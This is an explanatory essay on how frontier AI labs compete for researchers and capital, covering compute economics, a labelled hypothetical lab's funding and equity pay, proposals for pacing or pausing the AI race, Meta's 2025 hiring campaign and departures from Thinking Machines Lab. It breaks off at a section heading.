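# The competition for AI researchers and capital, and the case for slowing the AI race

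## How AI companies turn money and staff into models

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training them takes compute, meaning computing work and the chips that perform it, and researchers who know how to use it well. Both are scarce and expensive, so the labs raise money from investors on a scale unprecedented for private firms and bid against one another for staff. Many people outside the labs, and by 2026 a good number inside them, argue that this competition pushes developers to build more capable systems faster than anyone can understand or control them.

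In December 2026 the leading American labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, while Google's and Meta's labs use their parent companies' hardware. Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai compete with the American labs, often through open-weight models, whose internal numbers the developer publishes so that others can run them. Inference providers such as Baseten and Fireworks AI run models for customers and charge by use, but train no frontier models of their own.

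### Training and inference

A language model is a large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. Training sets the numbers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, separates training into two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In the first, pretraining, software passes an enormous body of text through the model in batches, adjusting the numbers after each one so that the model predicts the next fragment of text a little better. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as solving a science problem or writing code, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Training takes thousands of chips for weeks or months because each of the trillions of text fragments requires arithmetic with a large part of the model's numbers.

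Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. One answer costs very little compared with a training run, but the cost recurs with every request and grows with the number of customers. Renbarger and Weber (2026) point out in *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* that providers must also keep chips switched on for long hours so that they can answer whenever a request comes in. Training and inference overlap, because training by reinforcement learning has the model generate many attempts and so consists largely of inference.

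Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference for about a billion users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute and 12.3 percent of the $216 million that Z.ai spent. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but the companies differ greatly in size and business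 model, and each spent most of its research money on finding out how to build the model.

### What researchers add

Researchers choose which experiments to run, which data to train on, and which methods to use in the expensive final training run. When they choose well, a given amount of compute yields a better model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses this gain as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. A lab's "effective compute" is that factor multiplied by its actual compute. If a new training recipe cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, a lab with 10,000 chips can train a model that would have taken 30,000 chips under the old one.

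The rate of these gains is quite uncertain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates a factor of about six each year. Other estimates for pretraining range widely, from 1.1 to 300, because outsiders often do not know how much compute went into a model and have to fit trends to a few data points. Epoch AI's survey of these estimates gives its author's best guess as ten, with an 80 percent interval from two to fifty.

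The sources of gains in training efficiency are also less clear than they once seemed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the different combinations. Better data cut the compute needed for the same test results by a factor of 12.0, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn against concluding that model design matters little, because much of the research on it has gone into making larger training runs possible by keeping the calculations stable and within the chips' memory. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reach a compatible result. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier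 estimate of 22,000-fold. In further experiments, they traced much of the gap to methods whose benefit grows with the amount of compute.

If that is right, good researchers and chips make each other more valuable, so researchers are worth most to the companies that already have the most chips. Companies also bid for people because someone who has seen many experiments fail knows which ones a new employer can skip. Denain and Wu looked for such savings among companies that follow the frontier, which should spend relatively less on experiments. MiniMax fitted the prediction and Z.ai did not, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. A large firm can also acquire this knowledge all at once through a hire-and-license deal, or reverse acquihire, in which it hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company.

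### From investment to revenue: an invented example

An imaginary lab called Alder raises $2 billion in a funding round, which is a sale of new shares to a group of investors. The investors and the founders agree on a price per share that values the whole company, including the new money, at $10 billion. This is called the post-money valuation, and at that price the new investors own 20 percent of Alder. The $10 billion is calculated by applying the price of the new shares to every share in the company, and nobody has paid that amount.

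Alder spends $1.2 billion of the money on renting chips for research and $300 million on salaries. It sets aside another $300 million for the chips that will serve customers, and $200 million for data and everything else. Suppose that a tenth of the research compute, $120 million, goes to the final training run. Denain and Wu convert between calculations and dollars with a formula that looks like this in words:

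cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Assumed prices range from $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At $2, Alder's $120 million buys 60 million chip-hours, enough to run 30,000 chips for about twelve weeks. The standard chip used in this estimate can do about 10^15 operations a second. If Alder gets a quarter of that in practice, the run comes to roughly 5 × 10^25 operations.

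By the same arithmetic, a method that makes all of Alder's research compute go 10 percent further is worth about $110 million to the company, so Alder would pay a great deal for someone who could find one. It does not have that much cash to spare for salaries, so it offers equity pay, which is shares or rights to shares that the employee earns over several years. One researcher is granted shares worth $10 million at the price of the round and earns a quarter of them for each year she stays. If she leaves after the first year, she keeps $2.5 million worth.

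In the first six months after the model's release, customers pay $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million, $45 million and $50 million. Alder now reports annualized revenue of $600 million, which is the latest month's revenue times twelve, although it has taken in only $195 million. By the sixth month, the chips that serve these customers cost $30 million a month, which leaves $20 million. That is far too little to pay for the next model, on which Alder's managers want to spend several times as much as on the last.

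Alder returns to investors and raises $5 billion at a post-money valuation of $40 billion. The old shares, worth $10 billion after the first round, are now worth $35 billion. The researcher's grant has risen to $35 million on paper without costing Alder any cash. But $40 billion is more than sixty times the annualized revenue, which makes sense only if the investors expect much more growth from better models that rivals do not quickly overtake.

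To be sure of chips for those models, Alder signs a compute commitment, a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years. It must pay $3 billion a year for five years, even if sales disappoint. Real labs carry the same risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed obligations with customers who can leave at any time, and warns that weaker demand would reduce its margins.

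The last step is a public offering, in which a company first sells shares to the general public. In the United States, it must file a prospectus, on Form S-1, that sets out its finances and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers shares that Anthropic and some existing holders will sell, with each seller keeping the proceeds from its own shares. A listing thus raises capital and gives early investors and employees a market in which to sell their shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, so the law does not require it to put the share price above everything else.

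### Racing and slowing down

A capability race is competition in which each developer speeds up because it expects its rivals to do so. Suppose Alder's managers want to spend six months studying their newest model before they train the next. If their rival Birch does not wait, Birch will have the better product. Alder will then lose customers, its share price will fall, and it will lose the researchers whose pay depends on that price. If Birch does wait, Alder can take the lead by pressing on. Alder seems to gain from pressing on in either case, and Birch's managers can reason the same way, although both companies might prefer that both wait. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the labs. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies describe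 the same "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

The phrase "either case" is the argument's weak point. Managers who believed the next model would probably cause a catastrophe would have reason to stop regardless of what Birch did. Two companies that could check on each other could also agree to wait together, which is why so much of the debate is about verification.

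Proposals for slowing the AI race include a pause, which would stop some kind of AI development for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people proposed a pause as early as 2023. He thinks it made little sense then, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He has since come to support slowing down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

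He supports pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow across all the leading developers, without necessarily halting anything. Companies would take enough time to align each model, meaning to make its goals and behavior match what they intend, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Kaplan describes one possible mechanism, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Labs would adopt common limits based on measurements of their models, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. A lab that reached a limit early would have to wait there, so pacing can include something very like a pause. The choice of word still matters politically. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the employees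 gathered signatures successfully partly because they avoided the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" and asked only for the tools to slow down later.

A prohibition goes further by forbidding the development of some kind of system until those who want to build it show that the ban should end. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition only on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories would lift the ban only once there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such AI safely and controllably.

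Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Dave Karpf (2026) doesn't trust Amodei to set the pace, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* he agrees with him about these incentives and blames an unregulated contest for market share and "investor cash". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that the company will accept limits on its speed only if the rest of the industry does too.

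Yet the same resources might also help companies be more cautious. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs slow down by moving chips from capabilities research to other work. In its example, research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. A lab with a compute commitment could keep using and earning from the chips it has to pay for, provided that customers wanted that much more of its existing models. Hiring may also encourage caution as well as speed. Amodei says that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He has a stake in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible where a few hundred people are worth so much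 to their employers. The bidding for researchers, the funding rounds and the proposals of 2025 and 2026 therefore all bear on whether the way these firms hire and raise money makes it harder to slow down.

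## Meta's 2025 hiring campaign and the price of a researcher

In early 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could afford to build data centers on a scale few competitors could match, but its models had fallen behind. Its Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception in April, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, began calling people for advice. One of them was Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that labels the data on which other firms train their models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) relays the two men's account from a podcast they appeared on together in October 2026. Two days after the call, Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. As Zuckerberg remembers it, the memo began with "talent density", the idea that a lab needs a small number of exceptional people more than a large staff. Wang also recommended being willing to start from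 scratch.

### From Scale AI to a new lab

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and recruited Wang, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. The price valued Scale at a little over $29 billion, about double its valuation a year earlier. Meta's stake carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). As in a hire-and-license deal, Meta did not buy the company, which may have spared it some antitrust scrutiny, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The money also bought priority access to Scale's data operations, so nobody can say how much of it Meta paid to recruit Wang.

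Meta had also tried to buy whole companies, including Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Safe Superintelligence turned it down, and Zuckerberg then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. He also hired Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub who ran a venture capital firm with Gross. On June 30 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published in full. Wang would lead the lab with Friedman, and a small group inside it would start work on a new generation of models "to get to the frontier in the next year or so".

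The memo named eleven other recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, and most of the rest from Google and Anthropic. Several had led work that Meta badly needed. Trapit Bansal had helped create OpenAI's reasoning models, a kind of model that Meta had not yet released. Jack Rae had been a technical lead on pretraining for Google's Gemini. Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. He met candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe and visited others at theirs, sometimes bringing homemade soup.

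OpenAI lost the most people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in mid-June that Meta was offering his staff "$100 million signing bonuses", and boasted that nobody of significance had accepted, but within days several significant people had. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something" and that managers were "recalibrating comp", according to *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* (Kopytoff, 2025). Altman, by contrast, told the researchers who remained that Meta had failed to get its first choices and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", in a message quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

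OpenAI offered money as well as an appeal to mission. Its equity pay was already high. Stock-based compensation grew more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion, more than the company's revenue, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, another DeepLearning.AI article. By the start of 2026, OpenAI was offering more stock than its competitors and had paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. It had also shortened the vesting schedule for new employees, which is the time they must stay before their equity becomes theirs. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive, but it also lets employees leave sooner without losing that equity.

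Apple declined to match Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team. Elon Musk's xAI, which called Meta's offers "insane", hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta.

### What Meta offered

The Scale investment, Wang's appointment and the names in the memo are on record, but individual researchers' pay is not. Almost every pay figure comes from Altman or from reports in Wired, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, and Meta has disputed several. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collects many of the claims and responses.

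| Reported offer | Who reported it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | Altman | Meta's chief technology officer told employees that $100 million was total compensation for some new hires. Lucas Beyer, one of three recruits said to have received such a bonus, called it "fake news". |
| Up to $300 million over four years | Wired | A Meta spokesman said such statements were false. |
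| $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, with up to $100 million in the first | New York Times | Meta declined to comment on recruits' pay. |
| $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang | Bloomberg | Meta declined to comment on recruits' pay. |
| Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years for Andrew Tulloch | Wall Street Journal | Meta called the reports "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down. |

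Both sides had an interest in how large these numbers seemed. High figures let Altman tell his staff that anyone who left was a mercenary, while Meta had thousands of existing employees who might ask why they earned so much less. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, disputed the phrase "signing bonus" but still confirmed that a few people had each received an offer worth $100 million in total. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025) reports that Zuckerberg called many of the published numbers inaccurate but acknowledged "an absolute premium for the best and most talented people". It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Meta made nine-figure offers to a small number of people, though the contracts that would give exact terms are unpublished.

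The $1.5 billion figure for Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, is the largest and deserves the least weight, because it assumed the highest possible bonuses and an excellent run for Meta's shares. He joined Meta a few months later for pay that neither side disclosed, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). The reported packages are also far above what most researchers earn. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay: about $50,000 for a university postdoc, about $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and more than $30 million for the stars. A $300 million package over four years comes to $75 million a year.

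### Cash, shares and time

Meta's recruits receive a signing bonus, a salary and Meta stock. Bloomberg reported that Meta usually ties the stock to performance and may spread it over more than the standard four years. OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* quotes Wired's sources as saying that the first year's stock vests immediately. Both reports can be true, since terms differ from person to person and one contract can vest the first year's stock immediately and the rest over a long period.

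Suppose that a researcher accepts a package with a headline value of $300 million. She gets $20 million in cash for signing, a salary of $1 million a year, and $276 million in shares at the price on the day she joins. Shares worth $84 million become hers in the first year, and another $64 million worth in each of the next three. Her first year is therefore worth $105 million and each later year $65 million. If she leaves after one year, she keeps the $105 million and gives up $195 million. If she stays but Meta's share price halves after the first year and never recovers, she ends up with $204 million. (These terms are invented, but they fit the reports.)

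Stock options would carry greater risk. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so the holder gains nothing by exercising it if the market price falls below that level. Axios describes the packages as weighted toward options and warns that their value "could largely evaporate".

Even so, Meta's stock was easier to sell in 2025 than equity in OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's shares are publicly traded, so recruits can sell them as soon as they vest, whereas employees of a private company have to wait for a listing or a company-arranged sale. Some of the headline sum only replaced what recruits gave up. A researcher who leaves behind $40 million in unvested OpenAI equity needs about that much from Meta to break even.

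### What a small saving is worth

Zuckerberg explains the pay by saying that researchers are cheap compared with data centers. He told The Information that their pay was "still quite small compared to the overall investment". In remarks quoted by Siegler, he argued that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the "50 or 70" best researchers. If Meta paid seventy people $75 million a year each, far more than anyone has reported, the total would be $5.25 billion a year. Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and the company expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

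That comparison shows only that Meta can afford the researchers. To justify the price, they have to make the compute more productive. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute gains $100 million a year from a method that saves 1 percent, whether it pockets the money or trains a better model with it. The saving at which a hire pays for herself is

break-even saving = yearly pay ÷ yearly spending on compute

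For the $300 million package that is $75 million ÷ $10 billion, or 0.75 percent.

At a lab with $1 billion of compute a year, the same researcher would have to save 7.5 percent of it, compared with 53 percent at a lab with MiniMax's $141 million. This difference helps explain why the biggest offers come from the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI argues in another essay that labs with more compute probably also have the best researchers, because they can pay to poach them. Even early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

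A saving of 0.75 percent also looks small compared with the general rate of progress. If training methods improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they improve by 0.75 percent about every day and a half. A researcher would therefore justify her pay if her work put the lab a day and a half ahead of where it would otherwise be.

### Where the sum is weak

An advantage of a day and a half is also nearly impossible to observe. Large teams build these models, and no company can repeat a year without a particular researcher to see what difference she made. Managers have to judge her contribution from her past work, which was also done in a team. Amy Anton, who recruits AI specialists for the investment firm Lightspeed, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that even a very talented group needs cohesion and that "it's not great to just have a trophy case of researchers".

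The calculation also compares hiring the star with hiring nobody, when the lab would really have hired someone else. Suppose that she saves 1 percent, worth $100 million a year, and that a less famous researcher on $5 million would have saved 0.8 percent, worth $80 million. After pay, the lab gains $25 million from the star but would have gained $75 million from the other researcher. Paying for the star makes sense only if she saves much more than the other researcher would. That may well be true in a field where a few people have led the biggest training runs, but the break-even figure doesn't show it.

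Leaks shorten the period for which the researcher can be credited with the savings. If Meta would have learned the method six months later anyway, from a publication or its next recruit, the researcher has brought it only half a year of savings, and the break-even point over a year doubles to 1.5 percent. A leak from Meta to a rival reduces the researcher's value less, because Meta still saves the compute even though it loses its lead.

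If the researcher leaves, Meta stops paying her and keeps using her methods. Under the hypothetical package, Meta would have paid her $105 million if she left after one year, and a method that saved 1.05 percent in that year alone would cover it. The more serious loss is that she can take what she learned at Meta to a competitor.

Meta was probably paying for more than compute savings. Anton points out that a famous name draws other recruits, as a star quarterback does for a football team. Meta may also have had to pay extra because, as The Wall Street Journal found, its history as a laggard in generative AI had made some candidates hesitate. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that if the right person could raise Meta's 2024 profit of $62.4 billion by 10 percent, $100 million would be too little. He adds that nobody yet knows how transformative AI will be, or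 whether one winner will take the market, so "it's not obvious that they're being over- or underpaid".

Goldfarb's uncertainty seems right. The arithmetic makes nine-figure pay plausible for a lab of Meta's size but doesn't show that any particular researcher was worth it. It also gives the most a company should pay, but the actual price depends on what the next bidder offers. One company's high bid therefore raises costs for every company, including the pay of people who never meant to leave. Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025) reports that Meta named employee compensation among its growing costs that October.

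### What Meta had by late 2026

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The model beat its rivals on a demanding test of health questions, but Meta admitted that it lagged in coding and long autonomous tasks (Fortune, 2026). Meta released an update in July and claimed that it surpassed earlier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). In September, the company launched Muse, an assistant app that people downloaded more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks.

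Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on October 12. Unlike the Llama models, both are proprietary. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The score tied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Such rankings change with each round of releases. Still, Zuckerberg had wanted to reach the frontier in "the next year or so", and about fifteen months later Meta had a model within two points of the top score.

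It is hard to say how much of this Meta owes to its recruits, because it changed nearly everything else at the same time. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a "ground-up overhaul" and training at Prometheus, a data center that draws power on the scale of a gigawatt. Meta reports that Muse Wonder Full does better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark would predict, and credits larger and stronger base models. That suggests compute mattered at least as much as clever methods. But Meta was already spending heavily on chips when Llama 4 disappointed, so that spending had not been enough by itself.

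Wang recalls that at a gathering of executives in late 2025, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside many times to warn him that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". She was worried about Meta's whole investment, which Zuckerberg offhandedly put at "$100 billion or $200 billion". The researchers' pay was a small part of what Meta stood to lose.

Wang was still running the lab in October 2026, but Tulloch had gone. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he left in September, within about a year of arriving, after delaying his departure until Meta launched Muse. His case suggests that equity pay has a limited ability to keep researchers, since even one of the best-paid employees in the industry stayed only until a product launched. Meta was still hiring, and in August it recruited Luke Metz from OpenAI. Fried (2026),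 in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, calls him the latest leading researcher to move between several rival labs. A few well-known cases can't show how often researchers left, but they suggest that Meta was getting their expertise for a year or two at a time.

### What universities lose

The people on Wang's list learned much of their trade at universities. Many have doctorates from places such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and seven of the eleven earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Companies have been hiring such researchers away from universities for more than a decade. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's staff already cost about $345,000 each, by a New York Times estimate, and top pay in the field had reached about $500,000 by 2017.

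Sanders and Schneier argue in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Nature, 2026) that the latest offers could make this worse, because technical experts on modest salaries who see what Meta pays may reconsider their careers. As evidence that universities are already losing the people they can least spare, they cite a 2025 paper that modeled career moves using data from nearly seven million publications. By its estimate, a very highly cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times as likely to leave for a company in the next year as a ten-year veteran with average citations.

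That ratio compares two groups that differ in both age and citations, and it doesn't show how many people move. If one in 10,000 average veterans left each year, one in 100 young stars would leave. The paper also appeared in 2025, so it can hardly have measured the effect of offers that Meta made that summer. The article's leading example, a package of $250 million over four years, matches the one reported for Deitke, who had already dropped out of the University of Washington, worked at a nonprofit institute and co-founded a startup, so it doesn't show Meta hiring a professor away from a university. The evidence for a long-running loss of promising young researchers is stronger than the evidence for a sudden loss caused by Meta.

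Pay may not be the main attraction. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, says that top researchers have to apply their mathematics and engineering on systems with thousands of chips. Few universities have such systems. Zuckerberg says that having "the most compute per researcher" helps Meta attract the best people. If he is right, higher academic salaries would bring back only some of the researchers who leave, and universities would also need far more computing power.

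In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and Bharat Chandar explain why they passed up the labs' pay and stayed at universities while friends and colleagues left. They worry less about lost discoveries than about who will understand the technology. Lab staff work with models months ahead of anything the public can use, and as professors and students join them, the expertise society needs to govern AI becomes concentrated in what Frazier and Chandar call the "Silicon Tower".

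Governments also have difficulty competing for AI specialists. Axios notes that a specialist with even modest talent can now expect to earn tens of millions of dollars, and asks why such a person would choose public service. The outside evaluators that Amodei's pacing proposal relies on would have to come from the same small pool.

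## Thinking Machines Lab and the difficulty of keeping researchers

Frontier labs use money and chips to draw researchers away from universities, and the richest labs recruit from younger AI companies in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab lost more of its founders this way than almost any other startup. Mira Murati launched it in February 2025, having led the development of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as OpenAI's chief technology officer. The team she started with included people who had trained early versions of ChatGPT. By July 2026, four of the company's six co-founders had left.

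### Two billion dollars for a team

Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led an investment of nearly $2 billion in the company in June 2025, at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money. The company announced the round in July at a valuation of $12 billion, which included the new money. The investors together received about a sixth of the company, which had no product at the time. DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b* lists Nvidia, AMD and Cisco among the other investors.

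At that stage investors have little to judge except the people. If a successful frontier lab would be worth $300 billion and a failed one nothing, an investor who buys in at a $12 billion valuation breaks even on average if the startup has a 4 percent chance of success, ignoring the wait and any dilution from later rounds. Nobody can measure that chance, but investors can more easily believe in it for a team that built ChatGPT than for an unknown one. If the lab struggles, a large company may still buy it for its staff. Meta considered buying Thinking Machines in 2025.

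The company's first product, Tinker, came out that October. It lets developers fine-tune open-weight models (train them further on their own data) without managing the chips. Soon afterwards the company was seeking up to $5 billion more at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*.

### How the founders left

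Andrew Tulloch was the first to leave, joining Meta in October 2025. Three more people left together in January 2026: Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer; Luke Metz, another co-founder; and Sam Schoenholz, a founding researcher. According to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, the three were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that Zoph have the final say over technical decisions. Murati answered that she was unhappy with Zoph's recent productivity. The three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving as a group.

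Murati then announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, and Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message. OpenAI hired all three. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the hires, wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Two other researchers left Thinking Machines the same week. Metz moved to Meta in August, so he worked for three rival labs within eight months.

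Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (May 2026) has the best count of the losses. Based on LinkedIn profiles and four sources, it found that 13 of the 42 founding employees had left in about fifteen months, or roughly a quarter of the founding team per year at a steady rate. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. Rivals wanted the founding employees most, so the figure is a poor guide to how long ordinary staff stay. Total headcount had more than quadrupled over the same period, to over 150.

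Many of the departures came soon after the "one-year cliff," when employees receive the first portion of their shares. Anyone who leaves earlier gets none, and those who stay receive the remaining shares monthly. For example, a hypothetical grant of 0.4 percent of Thinking Machines over four years would be worth $48 million at the $12 billion valuation. The employee would receive shares worth $12 million at twelve months and another $1 million worth each month after that. If she left just after the cliff, she would give up $36 million but still profit from the first $12 million if the startup succeeded without her. A rival that offered her more than $36 million over the next three years, in cash or in shares she could sell, would probably have outbid the startup. Some founding employees received offers in the hundreds of millions.

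Dan Walter, a compensation consultant, told Business Insider that retention at technology startups was the lowest he had ever seen. Some in his business now want the vesting cliff to come after five years. That would keep early employees longer but make a startup's offer look worse next to one from OpenAI, which has shortened its vesting schedule.

In July 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave. She wrote that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically", and that she wanted a narrower and more predictable role. Within two days OpenAI confirmed that it was rehiring her, reportedly to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* presents the move as ironic because the whole industry is racing to solve that problem. But a researcher with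 one defined project can have a much narrower job than a co-founder, even if the project is important.

### What the investors still own

Investors own shares in a company, and the company owns its cash, code, models and contracts but has no claim on its founders' future work. A firm that buys a startup pays the shareholders, and a firm that makes a hire-and-license deal pays the startup for its technology. Meta instead hired seven people one at a time and paid only them, so it got a sixth of the founding team without paying the investors anything.

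Investors have some protection when employees leave. Departing employees normally forfeit their unvested shares, which the company can grant to their replacements. Venture investors also usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back from a sale before other shareholders receive anything. If Thinking Machines had sold for $3 billion on those terms, the investors could have taken their $2 billion first and left $1 billion for everyone else. These terms also make employees' shares riskier, which gives them another reason to leave when the company seems to be in trouble.

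The later funding talks roughly indicate how much the departures hurt the company. Investors were uneasy in January, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. In March Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum, and Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, starting early in 2027. By September the company was discussing raising $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion or more. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) traces these figures to a briefing Andreessen Horowitz gave its own investors. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026) relays a report that the talks were still going on in November, for $5 billion at the same valuation.

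The valuation under discussion fell from $50 billion to about $40 billion, still more than three times the 2025 valuation. Neither figure comes from a completed deal. Nvidia also sells chips to the company it is funding, so it has a reason to invest that other investors lack.

By then the company had models to value as well as researchers. In July it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, notes that the lab built the model for companies to fine-tune and admitted it was not the best available. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, came out in November and scored 31 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, up from 13 for the earlier small model. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The team had kept improving without most of its founders. It had also hired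 well. Its new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, came from Meta and created PyTorch, software that much of the field uses to train models. When Business Insider asked the head of another startup, Axiom Math, who tried hardest to poach her researchers, she named Thinking Machines.

Investors in Safe Superintelligence are betting even more on the founder's reputation than those in Thinking Machines. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion for it in 2024 and has said that it might release no product until it finds a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the company had released no model and said almost nothing about what it was building. Losing its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta did less obvious damage than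 the departures at Thinking Machines, perhaps because investors had backed the company for Sutskever, who stayed. If he left, they would have very little.

### What a researcher takes along

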